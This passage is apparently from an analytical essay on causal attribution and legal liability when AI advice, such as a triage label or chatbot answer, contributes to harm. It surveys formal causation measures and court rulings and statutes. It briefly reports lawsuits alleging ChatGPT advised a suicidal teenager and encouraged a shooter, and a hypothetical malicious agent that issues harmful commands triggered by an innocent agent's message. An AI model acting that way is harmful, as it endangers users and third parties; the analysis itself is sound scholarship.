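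Halpern sees advantages in both the earlier versions and the 2015 version. The earlier versions match the ordinary view that each of two sufficient factors is a cause. The 2015 version distinguishes two situations that the earlier ones treat alike. In his example, company A dumps 100 kg of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. Under the 2015 version, if it takes 120 kg to kill the fish, each company is a cause. If it takes 50 kg, only the two together are a cause. If it takes 80 kg, A alone is a cause and B isn't part of any cause.

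The philosopher J. L. Mackie similarly held that in cases of overdetermination, all the factors together are the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this doesn't help a court, which has to establish each party's responsibility separately unless they acted in concert. An auditor asking about one supplier's tool has the same problem. The easiest solution, which Halpern suggests and Beckers adopts when discussing examples, is to treat "part of a cause" as meaning "cause". NESS and the 2015 definition then agree on all five cases.

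For at least 300 of the 400 patients sent home on a wrong label, the label changed the decision, so the but-for test is enough to show that it caused the discharge. The label can fail but-for and still pass the NESS test or the Halpern-Pearl definition in at most the other 100 cases.

### Verdicts depend on the variables

Under the 2015 definition, an auditor can change a verdict by adding variables to the model, even if its predictions stay the same. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started, and his construction also applies to the two-reader case. Suppose the discharge form has three boxes for the basis of the decision: "tool only", "reader only" and "both". We give each box a variable, and the patient goes home if any box is ticked. If we set X to 0 and hold "reader only" at its actual value, unticked, then no box is ticked and the patient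 stays, so the label is now a full cause. The reader's opinion becomes a full cause in the same way.

If we include only the "reader only" box, the equations are:

H = ¬X ∧ R

M = X ∨ H

Now the label is a cause and the reader's opinion isn't part of one. A model with only a "tool only" box would give the opposite result. For any given combination of the two opinions, all of these models predict the same decision.

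Halpern defends these shifts by arguing that including a variable shows that we care about the mechanism it describes. They are more of a concern when the person who draws up the model works for the supplier, since that person could choose variables that favor the supplier, even in a model with only three or four. An auditor with many files should therefore write one model for each type of case and keep to it.

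The choice of what to treat as background matters at least as much. The definitions let us change variables but not the background. Beckers points out that if Y = X ∨ U, and U is a background condition that holds, the Halpern-Pearl definitions can't identify X as a cause. For example, a clinician might read "low risk" and also think that the patient looks well, when either would have been enough for her decision. If we treat her impression as background, the label isn't a cause under any test. If we treat it as a variable, it works like the second reader's opinion, and the label passes NESS. This kind of overdetermination is probably the most common in practice, because every clinician has an impression of the patient and few hospitals pay for a second reader.

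Not everything should be a variable, though. Suppose that no treatment could have saved the patient, and let T = 1 represent that fact. The equation for his death is then Y = M ∨ T, which has the same form as in the two-reader case. The discharge becomes a cause of his death under NESS and part of a cause under the 2015 definition, which few people would accept. If T is left in the background, the discharge isn't a cause, and that seems right. A reasonable rule is to give a variable to each piece of advice or judgement whose contribution is in dispute, and to leave the patient's prognosis in the background.

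Under the 2005 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, whether something is a cause can also depend on the values a variable can take. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018) discusses two defendants who discharge 15 and 13 units of effluent when 14 units are enough to cause injury. If the first defendant could only discharge 15 units or none, the second defendant's discharge isn't a cause. If the first could also have discharged 4 units, the second's discharge is a cause, because 4 and 13 units together exceed 14. The 2015 version avoids this result by ruling out the imagined 4 units.

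Coarse values can also hide an effect. In the override case, M is either "home" or "hospital", so an ordinary ward and a monitored one both count as "hospital". A clinician who overrides the label may still be a little reassured by it and choose the ordinary ward. If the patient then deteriorates unnoticed, the label may have caused the harm, but the two-valued model can't represent that effect.

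### Judgements about what is normal

Some counterexamples can't be fixed by adding facts about what happened. In one, an assassin decides at the last moment not to poison a man's coffee. A bodyguard, unaware of this, puts in an antidote, and the man survives. Most people deny that the antidote caused his survival, but it is a cause under the 2005 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition and part of a cause under the 2015 version. The man survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, which is the same structure as in the forest fire and the two readers. Halpern concludes that no definition based on the equations alone can treat these cases differently.

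He fixes this by ranking possible situations according to how normal they are. When we look for a situation in which the effect disappears, we may use only those at least as normal as what actually happened. Poisoning someone's coffee is less normal than leaving it alone, so we can't use a situation in which the coffee is poisoned, and the antidote no longer counts as a cause.

The ranking is most useful for missed alerts. Halpern imagines a hospital with 100 doctors, one of whom is assigned to Billy and forgets to treat him, so Billy stays ill. He would have recovered if any of the other 99 had treated him, so their inaction passes the test as well. Halpern gives rank 1 to the situation where the assigned doctor treats Billy, rank 2 to what happened, and rank 3 to situations where a doctor treats him without being assigned to. Higher ranks are less normal, and situations less normal than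 what happened are excluded, so only the assigned doctor's omission remains a cause. The same reasoning makes the tool's failure to alert a cause and rules out the silence of the doctor from another ward.

Halpern describes higher-ranked situations as less likely. On that reading, if a tool misses most of the alerts it should raise, its silence counts as normal, and each further miss no longer counts as a cause. To count those misses as causes, we would have to rank situations by what the tool was supposed to do. But that brings judgements about duty into the test of causation, and Wright and Puppe argue that legal reasoning goes wrong when it mixes the two.

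The ranking can also rule out a cause that we wanted to keep. The chatbot's answer counted as a cause only because we considered a case in which the user gets no answer and doesn't search the web either. Someone who finds that case less normal than what happened could exclude it, and the answer would no longer count as a cause.

In a small model, an auditor doesn't need the ranking. It is simpler to list every omission that passes the test, since the list will be short, and then note separately who or what was supposed to give the warning. Readers can then see which part of the conclusion rests on an expectation about conduct.

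### The computation is easy in small models

Halpern proves that deciding whether a single factor is a cause under the 2015 definition is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every instance. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, the problem belongs to complexity classes that are thought to be harder still.

None of this matters with three or four variables. To find every cause of the harm, we can try each way of changing some variables, holding others fixed and leaving the rest alone. With n two-valued variables besides the harm, there are 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ combinations to check. The two-reader model has three such variables and so 19 combinations, and the signed-discharge model has four and so 65. A spreadsheet can handle either. With 30 variables there would be about 200 trillion, so the check could be difficult for a long log from many interacting AI agents, where someone might want a variable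 for every message.

### Nobody has the equation for the decision

The equation for M is a much more serious problem, even in the smallest model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of NESS argue that the reliable generalisations it needs exist almost only for inorganic physical processes. Diseases don't follow settled patterns, and human decisions follow them even less. If that is right, NESS applies to a narrow range of cases that excludes advice to a clinician. The same objection applies to Halpern-Pearl, which needs the equation just as much, and to but-for, although but-for only requires us to know what this clinician would have done with different output.

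Halpern raises a similar objection to NESS, using the example of a patient who dies after taking a new drug. We can't say whether the drug was part of a sufficient set unless we already know what it does. He thinks causal models do better because their equations state such assumptions openly, but the assumptions still need evidence. The equations also have to produce a single definite outcome. If a clinician might have made either decision on the same file, Halpern puts whatever determined the decision into the background variable U, which the auditor can't observe.

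In the two-reader case, the log may show only that the tool and the reader both rated the patient low risk and that the patient went home. The clinician could be someone who discharges on either opinion, someone who requires both, or someone who follows the reader and never looks at the tool. The tool's label is a cause under NESS but not under but-for in the first case, under both tests in the second, and under neither in the third. An auditor using NESS therefore doesn't have to settle the hard question of whether either opinion was enough or both were needed, but still has to find out whether the clinician took any notice of the tool.

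Halpern's general answer to uncertainty is to assign probabilities to the possible models. Suppose an auditor thinks it 40% likely that either opinion was enough for this clinician, 30% likely that she wanted both, and 30% likely that she ignored the tool. The label then has a 30% chance of being a cause under but-for and a 70% chance under NESS. To improve these estimates, the auditor would have to check her decisions in other files, especially those where the tool and the reader disagreed. If she usually sent patients home when only the tool said "low risk", its label was probably enough for her. If she usually kept them in, the auditor should look at the files where only the reader said "low risk", because a clinician who needs both opinions would have kept those patients in as well, while one who ignores the tool would have sent them home.

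## Can a harm be divided between the model and the human?

When the tool and the second reader both wrongly rate a patient "low risk", and either rating alone would have sent him home, the NESS test counts each of them as a cause. It doesn't measure how much each contributed. The supplier, the hospital and their insurers would probably like a percentage for each, and researchers have proposed several measures that resemble one.

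### Counting the changes

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, begin with an election. If Mr B wins 6–5, any one of his voters could have changed the result. If he wins 11–0, no single voter could, and each vote seems to matter less. Their degree of responsibility captures the difference:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the factor became decisive. In a 6–5 vote, nothing else has to change, so k is 0 and each of the six voters in the majority has degree 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch sides first, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. Anything that isn't a cause has degree 0. Chockler and Halpern use the 2001 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, which allows these imagined changes.

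If the clinician would act on either the tool's label or the reader's opinion alone, the label would become decisive with one change, if the reader disagreed. The label therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and so does the reader's opinion. If she needs both opinions to act, each is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

Now suppose that five advisers all wrongly say "low risk":

| The patient goes home if | k | Degree of each adviser | Sum |
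|---|---|---|---|
| At least one adviser says "low risk" | 4 | 1/5 | 1 |
| At least three do | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| All five do | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The sums differ because these degrees are not shares of the harm. When the clinician needs all five opinions, any one adviser could have prevented the discharge, so each gets the maximum degree. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use such degrees in an audit system for groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors, and warn that the degrees "need not sum to one".

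The clinician's decision also has a degree. If the patient would have been safe in hospital, her decision to discharge him gets a degree of 1. If she would have kept him in without the label, the label also gets 1. The label led to the decision, so changing either would have saved him. In the most ordinary case of harmful advice, then, the formula gives both the model and the human the maximum degree and does not divide the harm between them.

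The Shapley value, a method from game theory, produces shares that add up to 1. If the participants join one at a time, each one's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which their arrival brings about the result. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) favours a value of this kind because the degree of responsibility can miss differences between participants. In its example, three players all have degree 1/2, although one belongs to both of the smallest responsible groups and the others belong to only one each. But the Shapley value gives the tool and the reader one half each whether either opinion was enough or the clinician needed both, so it loses the distinction that the degree of responsibility was meant to capture.

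### What each party believed

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is an agent's average degree of responsibility over the situations the agent thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one of their rifles holds live bullets but not which one. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10.

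Suppose the clinician thought there was a 5% chance that the patient would come to harm at home but not in hospital. Her degree of responsibility for discharging the patient is 1 in those situations and 0 in the rest, so her degree of blame is 0.05. A lawyer might argue that she should have read a blood result that would have raised her estimate to 40%, which would make her degree of blame 0.4. If we use what she believes after the harm, it may be close to 1. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have relied on each of these three states of belief.

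Someone has to decide whose beliefs to use for the tool. A triage program may calculate a probability of harm, but a chatbot's answer often includes none. The supplier's beliefs seem a better choice, because test results and complaints show what the supplier knew or could have known.

### Comparing the team with people working alone

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, score a whole way of working. They compare the probability of a bad outcome under one policy, a, such as using an AI tool, with its probability under a reference policy, a′, such as leaving the work to people:

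δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(bad outcome under a) − P(bad outcome under a′)}

They then multiply the result by a discount based on the two policies' costs, so a tool that saves money is less blameworthy for the same increase in harm. A hospital may want to weigh savings against injuries, but an auditor should leave the discount out because it has nothing to do with what caused the injuries.

With the fictitious triage tool, clinicians send home 1,300 of 10,000 patients, and 1,520 of the 10,000 come to harm. Without it, they would send home 2,000, and 1,800 of the 10,000 would come to harm. The tool's blameworthiness is therefore 0 compared with no tool, even though some of its wrong labels led to injuries. Compared with a tool that is always right, its blameworthiness is 0.012.

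Qi and colleagues call an individual error "inevitable" if people working without the AI would also have made it, and "avoidable" if they wouldn't have. Responsibility for avoidable errors lies with the AI and whoever designed the mechanism that refers doubtful cases to a person. The human is responsible for inevitable errors if the AI asked for help. If it didn't ask, the AI and the designer are responsible, even though asking would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues justify this by holding that an AI system should always consider whether to ask.

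These rules suit a system that decides the easy cases by itself better than they suit one that gives advice. Suppose the AI refers a case to a doctor but also gives her a wrong reading, and she abandons the right answer because of it. She would have been right alone, so the error counts as avoidable and the rules assign it to the AI and the designer. But the reason for assigning it to them is that the AI should have asked for help, which it did.

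Their test on chest X-rays used a weak neural network as the AI and a stronger one in place of the doctor. Letting the weak network decide the cases it was confident about lowered the F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.896 to 0.831. Of the 158 errors, 73 were avoidable, 83 were inevitable and made without a request for help, and 2 were inevitable and made after a request for help. The rules therefore assign 156 errors to the AI and the designer, including 83 that the stronger network would have made too. The experimenters knew this only because they could run the stronger network alone on the same images. To find out the same thing, a hospital would need a doctor to judge each case without the tool.

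In the other test, GPT-4 replaced one of two people grading school essays. The combined grades scored 0.478 for agreement with the reference grades, where 1 is perfect agreement, and Qi and colleagues report 1 − 0.478 = 0.522 as the degree of blameworthiness. This isn't the quantity in their formula, because an agreement score is not a probability and they don't subtract a figure for two human graders, whose score might also have been below 1.

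### Worse off than what?

A harm can be divided between the model and the human only if a harm occurred. On the simplest account, an event harms you if you would have been better off without it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses two standard counterexamples. In the first, Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so on this account the heart attack did not harm him. In the second, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him.

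Beckers and colleagues add a default level of welfare. In their definition, an event harms a person if:

1. the outcome is worse for that person than the default; and
2. the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one, in the sense of the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition.

The heart attack now counts as a harm, because the default is being alive and the Halpern-Pearl definition handles preemption. Keeping the golf clubs counts only if Robin had reason to expect them. By the same reasoning, a customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter but not one in a country where nobody expects tips.

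A harm is "strict" only if the alternative would not have left the person even worse off. In their example, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary one, and its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a fence and injures him. This harms Bob, but not strictly, because his injuries would have been much worse if the car had done nothing. Bob replies that with a warning he could have avoided both collisions. If we add a warning to the car's options, and he is right, the harm becomes strict.

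The choice of default matters most in an example much like the triage tool. An AI system that is more accurate than doctors overall misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. His family may say that a human would have found it. The hospital may say that using the system was the best policy, and that the outcome should be compared only with others possible under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default and don't try to settle it. An auditor would have to choose the default in advance, as with the baseline.

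### A score for larger models

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, propose a graded score for models with many variables and with causes that work only some of the time. Halpern's definition asks whether there is any set of facts that, held fixed, makes the result depend on the factor. Their method, probabilistic causal impact, samples such sets and takes an average:

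1. Choose at random some suspected causes to test and some other facts to hold as they were.
2. Change the suspected causes and see whether the outcome changes.
3. Put them back to their actual values and see whether the outcome still occurs.
4. Repeat with new random choices, including new values for the unobserved background, and average the results.

Holding facts fixed matters in their example of a bank that checks the credit of most men but few women, and rejects everyone it doesn't check. It rejects a woman whose credit is bad without checking it. An older measure, the probability of necessity and sufficiency, assigns 0.18 to her credit and 0.045 to her gender. The new score ranks her gender higher, because some of the samples hold fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check.

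In the paper's benchmark, an exhaustive search for causes ran out of time at 17 variables. Sampling handled roughly 73 to 145 variables within a one-hour limit, and it attributed the outcome correctly 85% of the time at 89 variables. Sampling could help with a long log from many AI agents, but it needs a complete causal model, including the equation for each person's decision, and auditors seldom have such a model.

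The score also depends on how the analyst sets up the sampling. In a well-known puzzle, one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water and another empties his canteen. If the traveller drank before the canteen was emptied and the poison killed him, the poisoner scores 1/3 and the other enemy 5/24. Urbaniak and colleagues then make the poison unreliable and add a variable for whether the dose was fatal. Even when the evidence shows that the dose was fatal, the poisoner's score drops to 5/24, which was the other enemy's score in the first version. They explain that the poison was no less sufficient for the death, but the added variable changes the weights in the average. The poisoner still scores higher than the other enemy, whose score also falls, to 7/48.

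### Could any of these numbers be a percentage of fault?

An auditor could turn degrees of responsibility into percentages by dividing each by their sum. If the label and the clinician's decision both have degree 1, each gets 50%. But if a nurse had to countersign the discharge, her signature also has degree 1, and including it reduces each share to a third. The percentages would depend on how many causes the auditor included.

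Weighting the factors by size doesn't solve this. Chockler and Halpern suggest weights for a case where one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. They give each person an unweighted degree of responsibility of 1/2, but removing either load would have saved the porch, so by their own definition both degrees should be 1. Their weighted formula also gives 1 for both.

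Fault also depends on whether someone did something wrong, and the degree of responsibility doesn't measure this. Du and Chen describe how a malicious agent could exploit this. It issues a harmful command whenever an innocent agent has sent it a message, and otherwise behaves well. The innocent agent's message is then a but-for cause of the harm, with a degree of responsibility of 1. Their system therefore reports separately who had a duty, who breached it and whether the breach made a difference. Chockler and Halpern themselves say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure. They also cite a principle of American tort law that one wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury.

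Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the degree of responsibility roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. But people also consider what kind of agent is involved, which the formula leaves out. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* cites an earlier finding that people blame an AI system less than a human or a corporation for the same decision.

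The degree of blame comes closest to a figure that someone could be asked to pay. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a farmer sprays his field with insecticide, which raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. The neighbour catches one, at a cost of $300. If spraying never prevents a cold, the probability that it caused this one is 1/3. That is the farmer's degree of blame, judged after the event, and it suggests damages of $100. The remaining 2/3 is the probability that the spraying did not cause the cold, rather than someone else's share of the fault.

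### What graded scores are useful for

Graded scores are more useful for deciding what to repair. A degree of 1 usually means correcting that factor alone would have prevented the harm, while 1/2 means something else would have had to change as well. Suppose an auditor examines 100 harmful discharges, and the label has degree 1 in 70 of them and 1/2 in the other 30. Correcting the label would have prevented 70 of the harms, but to prevent the other 30, the hospital would also have had to correct the second reader. These counts are more informative than the average degree, 0.85.

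Preemption is an exception, as when a user would have found the same wrong dose on the web if the chatbot hadn't answered. The chatbot's answer has degree 1, because holding fixed that the user didn't search changes nothing that actually happened. Yet removing the answer would not have prevented the harm. Du and Chen's version of the formula also counts the facts held fixed, so it gives the chatbot's answer a degree of 1/2. They present their version as recovering the original degree, but the two differ here, and theirs is the better guide to what needs fixing because the web page was dangerous too.

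The main objection to reporting such scores is false precision. In the earlier example, the auditor thought it 40% likely that either opinion alone was enough for the clinician, 30% likely that she needed both and 30% likely that she ignored the tool. The label's expected degree is 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the auditor were certain that either opinion alone was enough. Someone who sees only the final figure can't tell whether the auditor knew how the clinician decided or was largely guessing.

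Like verdicts about causes, the scores also depend on the model, and they depend on the formula too. Halpern imagines one voter who controls eight votes and another who controls three, both backing the winner. If the larger voter could have split his votes, the smaller voter's score is 1/2. If we count how many of the possible splits would have made the smaller voter decisive, his score is 3/8. Halpern calls the 1/(k + 1) formula "naive" and says that 1/2ᵏ may sometimes match our intuitions better. With five advisers, any one of whom was enough, that would reduce each adviser's score from 1/5 to 1/16. Both formulas rank causes in the same order, because both depend only on k. An auditor who wants to grade causes could therefore report k, along with the changes it counts.

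## Does a free human decision break the causal chain?

In the hospital model, the clinician's decision is a variable like any other, so a wrong label can pass the but-for test even if she decided freely. Lawyers call such a factor a cause in fact. But courts don't hold people responsible for everything they cause in fact, and a later decision by somebody else is a common reason not to. English lawyers ask whether that decision was an intervening act that broke the "chain of causation", while American lawyers usually speak of proximate cause or scope of liability.

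The metaphor of a broken chain is misleading, because a judge's ruling that the chain is broken doesn't change how much the harm depended on the label. An auditor who finds that the label passes the but-for test should keep that finding and report separately on who should be held responsible for the harm.

### Free and informed acts

Hart and Honoré, whose work led to the NESS test, argued in their 1959 book *Causation in the Law* that under the ordinary idea of a cause, we normally trace a harm back no further than a free, deliberate and informed human act intended to bring it about. In one of their examples, a man drops a lighted cigarette into bracken. The fire is about to go out when a second man deliberately pours petrol on it, and the forest burns. We say the second man caused the forest fire, although it would not have happened without the cigarette.

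Unlike the man with the petrol, the clinician didn't want the patient to come to harm, and she relied on a label that she didn't know was false. For Hart and Honoré, an act is not fully voluntary if the person acts under a mistake or serious pressure. New York's highest court had reached a similar result long before, in *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852). It held a supplier liable for labelling a jar of belladonna, a poison, as dandelion extract, even though two druggists had resold it before a patient took it.

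On this view, a decision based on wrong advice seldom breaks the causal chain, because the advice leaves the person misinformed. Suppose instead that the clinician has seen an alarming blood result and discharges the patient anyway, because she can use the label as an excuse. She is much better informed, and many people would hold her mainly responsible. But she still doesn't intend the harm, so her decision doesn't meet Hart and Honoré's full condition for an intervening act.

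### Foreseeability

Under the main rival to this view, responsibility depends on whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen harm of this kind. If so, the defendant can still be responsible even when someone else deliberately commits a crime. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders slipped away from their supervisors at night and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable because damage of this kind was to be expected if the supervisors were careless.

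The supplier of the triage tool would struggle to argue that the clinician's decision was unforeseeable. It sells the tool for clinicians to rely on, and its own trials might show how much more often they send patients home when the label is wrong. It would do better to argue that this clinician would have discharged this patient anyway.

A general chatbot is a harder case. Tone (2026), writing for the American free-speech organisation FIRE, argues in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* that a developer whose model can answer questions on any topic has little reason to foresee one particular misuse. A publisher who prints instructions for attacking a named building has much more reason. That is true of a particular misuse, but whether the harm is foreseeable depends on how specifically we describe it. When a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, somebody will almost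 certainly act on a wrong dose, even though it is almost impossible to predict who. Courts that require only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable will favour the person harmed.

The two tests disagree mainly about users who intend the harm. If someone asks a chatbot for help with an attack and carries it out, Hart and Honoré's principle attributes the harm to the attacker alone. Under the foreseeability test, whether the developer is also responsible depends on what it knew or should have known. A user who makes an honest mistake because of wrong advice doesn't break the causal chain under either test, if such mistakes are foreseeable.

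### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

Under the learned-intermediary rule in American product law, the maker of a prescription drug normally has to warn the prescribing doctor, not the patient, and an adequate warning to the doctor satisfies the maker's duty to warn. The reasoning is that the doctor knows the patient, can weigh the risks for that patient, and controls access to the drug.

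The rule is about the duty to warn, but it also affects what a patient has to prove about causation. If the maker's warning to the doctor was too weak, the patient usually has to show that a stronger one would have changed the prescription. The claim often fails if the doctor already knew of the risk or would have prescribed the drug anyway. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), California's Supreme Court held that a patient can also prove causation through two human decisions, by showing that the doctor would have passed on the stronger warning and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment.

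A supplier of medical AI might argue that the clinician is a learned intermediary and that the manual warned her of errors. The argument is reasonable if the manual says, for example, that the tool often misses the disease in patients under 30, because she can then be more careful with those patients. It is much weaker if the manual says only that the tool can make mistakes. Knowing that one in ten of the fictitious tool's labels is wrong doesn't tell the clinician which ones are. Unlike a drug warning, which informs the doctor's judgement, a wrong label also gives her false information to base it on. Even so, *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of the legal and ethical literature, reports that traditional doctrine places liability squarely on clinicians, and that the opacity of AI systems makes it harder to establish what caused an error.

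The rule gives no help to the maker of a chatbot that advises patients directly, because no professional stands between them.

### When reliance is less than free and informed

People who hold the listener responsible often cite *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), which Tone discusses. A coal operator taunted a visitor into jumping into a trench full of water, and the visitor drowned. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the operator was not liable, because an adult in full possession of his faculties can accept or reject what he hears. Tone suggests treating much of what chatbots say as advice from a stranger.

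The visitor could see the water, but a person who asks a chatbot about a dose usually doesn't know the answer, and a wrong number looks no different from a right one. Their ability to discover the error depends on how much they know, how long they have and whether they can check another source. A clinician with a full file and twenty minutes makes a more informed decision than one who has only a label and a queue of patients waiting. Illness, youth or emotional dependence on the chatbot can also make a user less able to reject what it says.

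Professionals also face pressure to accept AI advice because rejecting it may look bad afterwards. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues tested this in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Each read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

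The American ratings are easiest to understand if we compare doctors who gave the same dose:

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Participants rated the doctor about 0.4 points lower for going against the AI, whichever dose the doctor chose. That is far from coercion, and the experiment measured opinions of a fictional doctor, not what real doctors do. The experimenters also told participants to assume causation. Still, a clinician who expects to be judged this way has a reason unrelated to the patient to follow the tool.

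### "Users can check"

In a German case about AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, Google argued that users were free to check what they read. The overviews had falsely linked two publishing companies to scams and subscription traps. On 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), granted an interim injunction against most of the statements. It held that the statements were Google's own, because the AI had composed a new text and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.

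Google argued that users can follow the links and know they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court held that both points might be true but made no difference. A speaker normally remains liable for a statement even if further research could disprove it. German courts already apply this to headlines, which many people read without reading the article. The overview likewise made sense by itself and gave no sign of being unreliable, so users had little reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to doubt every overview and open all the links. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that people are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears.

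This is a strong answer to the argument that responsibility shifts to users merely because they can check. It does not settle the case of the triage tool, because the false statement harmed the publishers' reputation directly, so nobody had to show that a reader believed the overview and then made a harmful decision. The injunction also didn't require Google to be at fault. Under the German rules the court applied, even someone who merely supports or exploits another person's free act can face an injunction if they had the legal power to prevent that act. A claim for damages by an injured user would raise different questions.

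Google said in June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). Other German rulings are mixed. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees courts converging towards liability and cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. But SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) contrasts the Munich ruling with one from Berlin four days later. The Berlin court, in a trademark case, treated AI Overviews as a search format and not as Google's own commercial communication, partly because a link supported each statement.

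Users can also take over responsibility by what they ask for. In a German copyright ruling (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), the court held the operators of a language model liable for infringing outputs because the operators controlled those outputs. Control could pass to a user who provoked the output, but not when the prompts were simple. By analogy, someone who asks a plain question about a dose has a better claim than someone who works hard to get around the chatbot's refusals.

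### What legislators and official bodies have done

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). Air Canada had tried a similar defence in a Canadian case and lost. It described its chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, according to Schneier and Sanders's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026).

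AB 316 does little for a patient harmed through AI advice. The supplier of a triage tool can blame the clinician instead of the tool, because the statute still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, applies the usual rules of causation to AI harms. According to a summary of its statement by the law firm Slaughter and May, a defendant is usually liable only for loss that would not have occurred but for its conduct, and only if no intervening act breaks the causal chain. A developer will probably not be liable if someone deliberately misuses the AI, unless the system was plainly dangerous or the developer ought to have stopped that person. It could be liable for harm by an AI acting autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable.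 Neither case covers the clinician who follows an AI's wrong label in good faith, because she isn't deliberately misusing the AI and it isn't acting autonomously. The Taskforce does say that professionals can be negligent if they fail to validate AI outputs, but her negligence wouldn't by itself excuse the supplier, since two parties can both be liable for one injury.

The EU has gone further by easing the claimant's burden of proof. Its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant must still generally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But a court must presume the causal link if the claimant establishes that the product was defective and that the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. It must also presume the defect, the link or both if technical or scientific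 complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what they have to prove is likely. The defendant can rebut either presumption.

Suppose a court finds the triage tool defective, and a patient whom it wrongly labelled "low risk" deteriorates at home. This harm is arguably typical of such a defect, so the supplier would have to show that the clinician would have discharged him anyway. The directive therefore shifts the burden of proving the hardest part of the but-for test from the patient to the supplier. The supplier also can't reduce what it owes the patient because the clinician contributed to the harm, although a court can reduce the award if the injured person was at fault. The patient is therefore better protected than a chatbot user who carelessly follows advice and injures himself. The directive may also not cover chatbot advice, because its preamble says that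 information is not a product.

The European Commission's draft AI Liability Directive of 2022, which it withdrew in 2025, contained its own presumption of causation. The presumption would not have covered cases where the AI only gave advice and a person then made the decision. The reason given in the preamble was that the damage could be traced to a human act as easily as in cases without AI. I think that reasoning is mistaken. The patient's injury is easy to trace to the discharge, but someone still has to find out whether the label led to the discharge.

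### Three American lawsuits

Tone cites a tracker that in August 2026 counted nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers in the United States. Three of them involve quite different decisions by the user, and the accounts of what the chatbot did are so far allegations.

In the first, the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself in 2025, allege that ChatGPT advised him on how to do it. They sued OpenAI in a California state court that August (Ayanian, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*), and the case was still pending in early 2026. OpenAI has denied causing his death and attributed it to his misuse of the product. California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. They also have an older rule for suicide that closely resembles Hart and Honoré's. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeal court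 held that a suicide is an independent intervening act if the person understood what he was doing and could control the impulse, but not if the defendant's negligence had produced an impulse he couldn't control. If the court applies that rule, Raine's state of mind could matter as much as what ChatGPT told him.

In the second case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who carried out the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the claim, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. His act was deliberate, so Hart and Honoré's principle strongly favours OpenAI. Under the foreseeability test, more depends on what his conversations with ChatGPT revealed.

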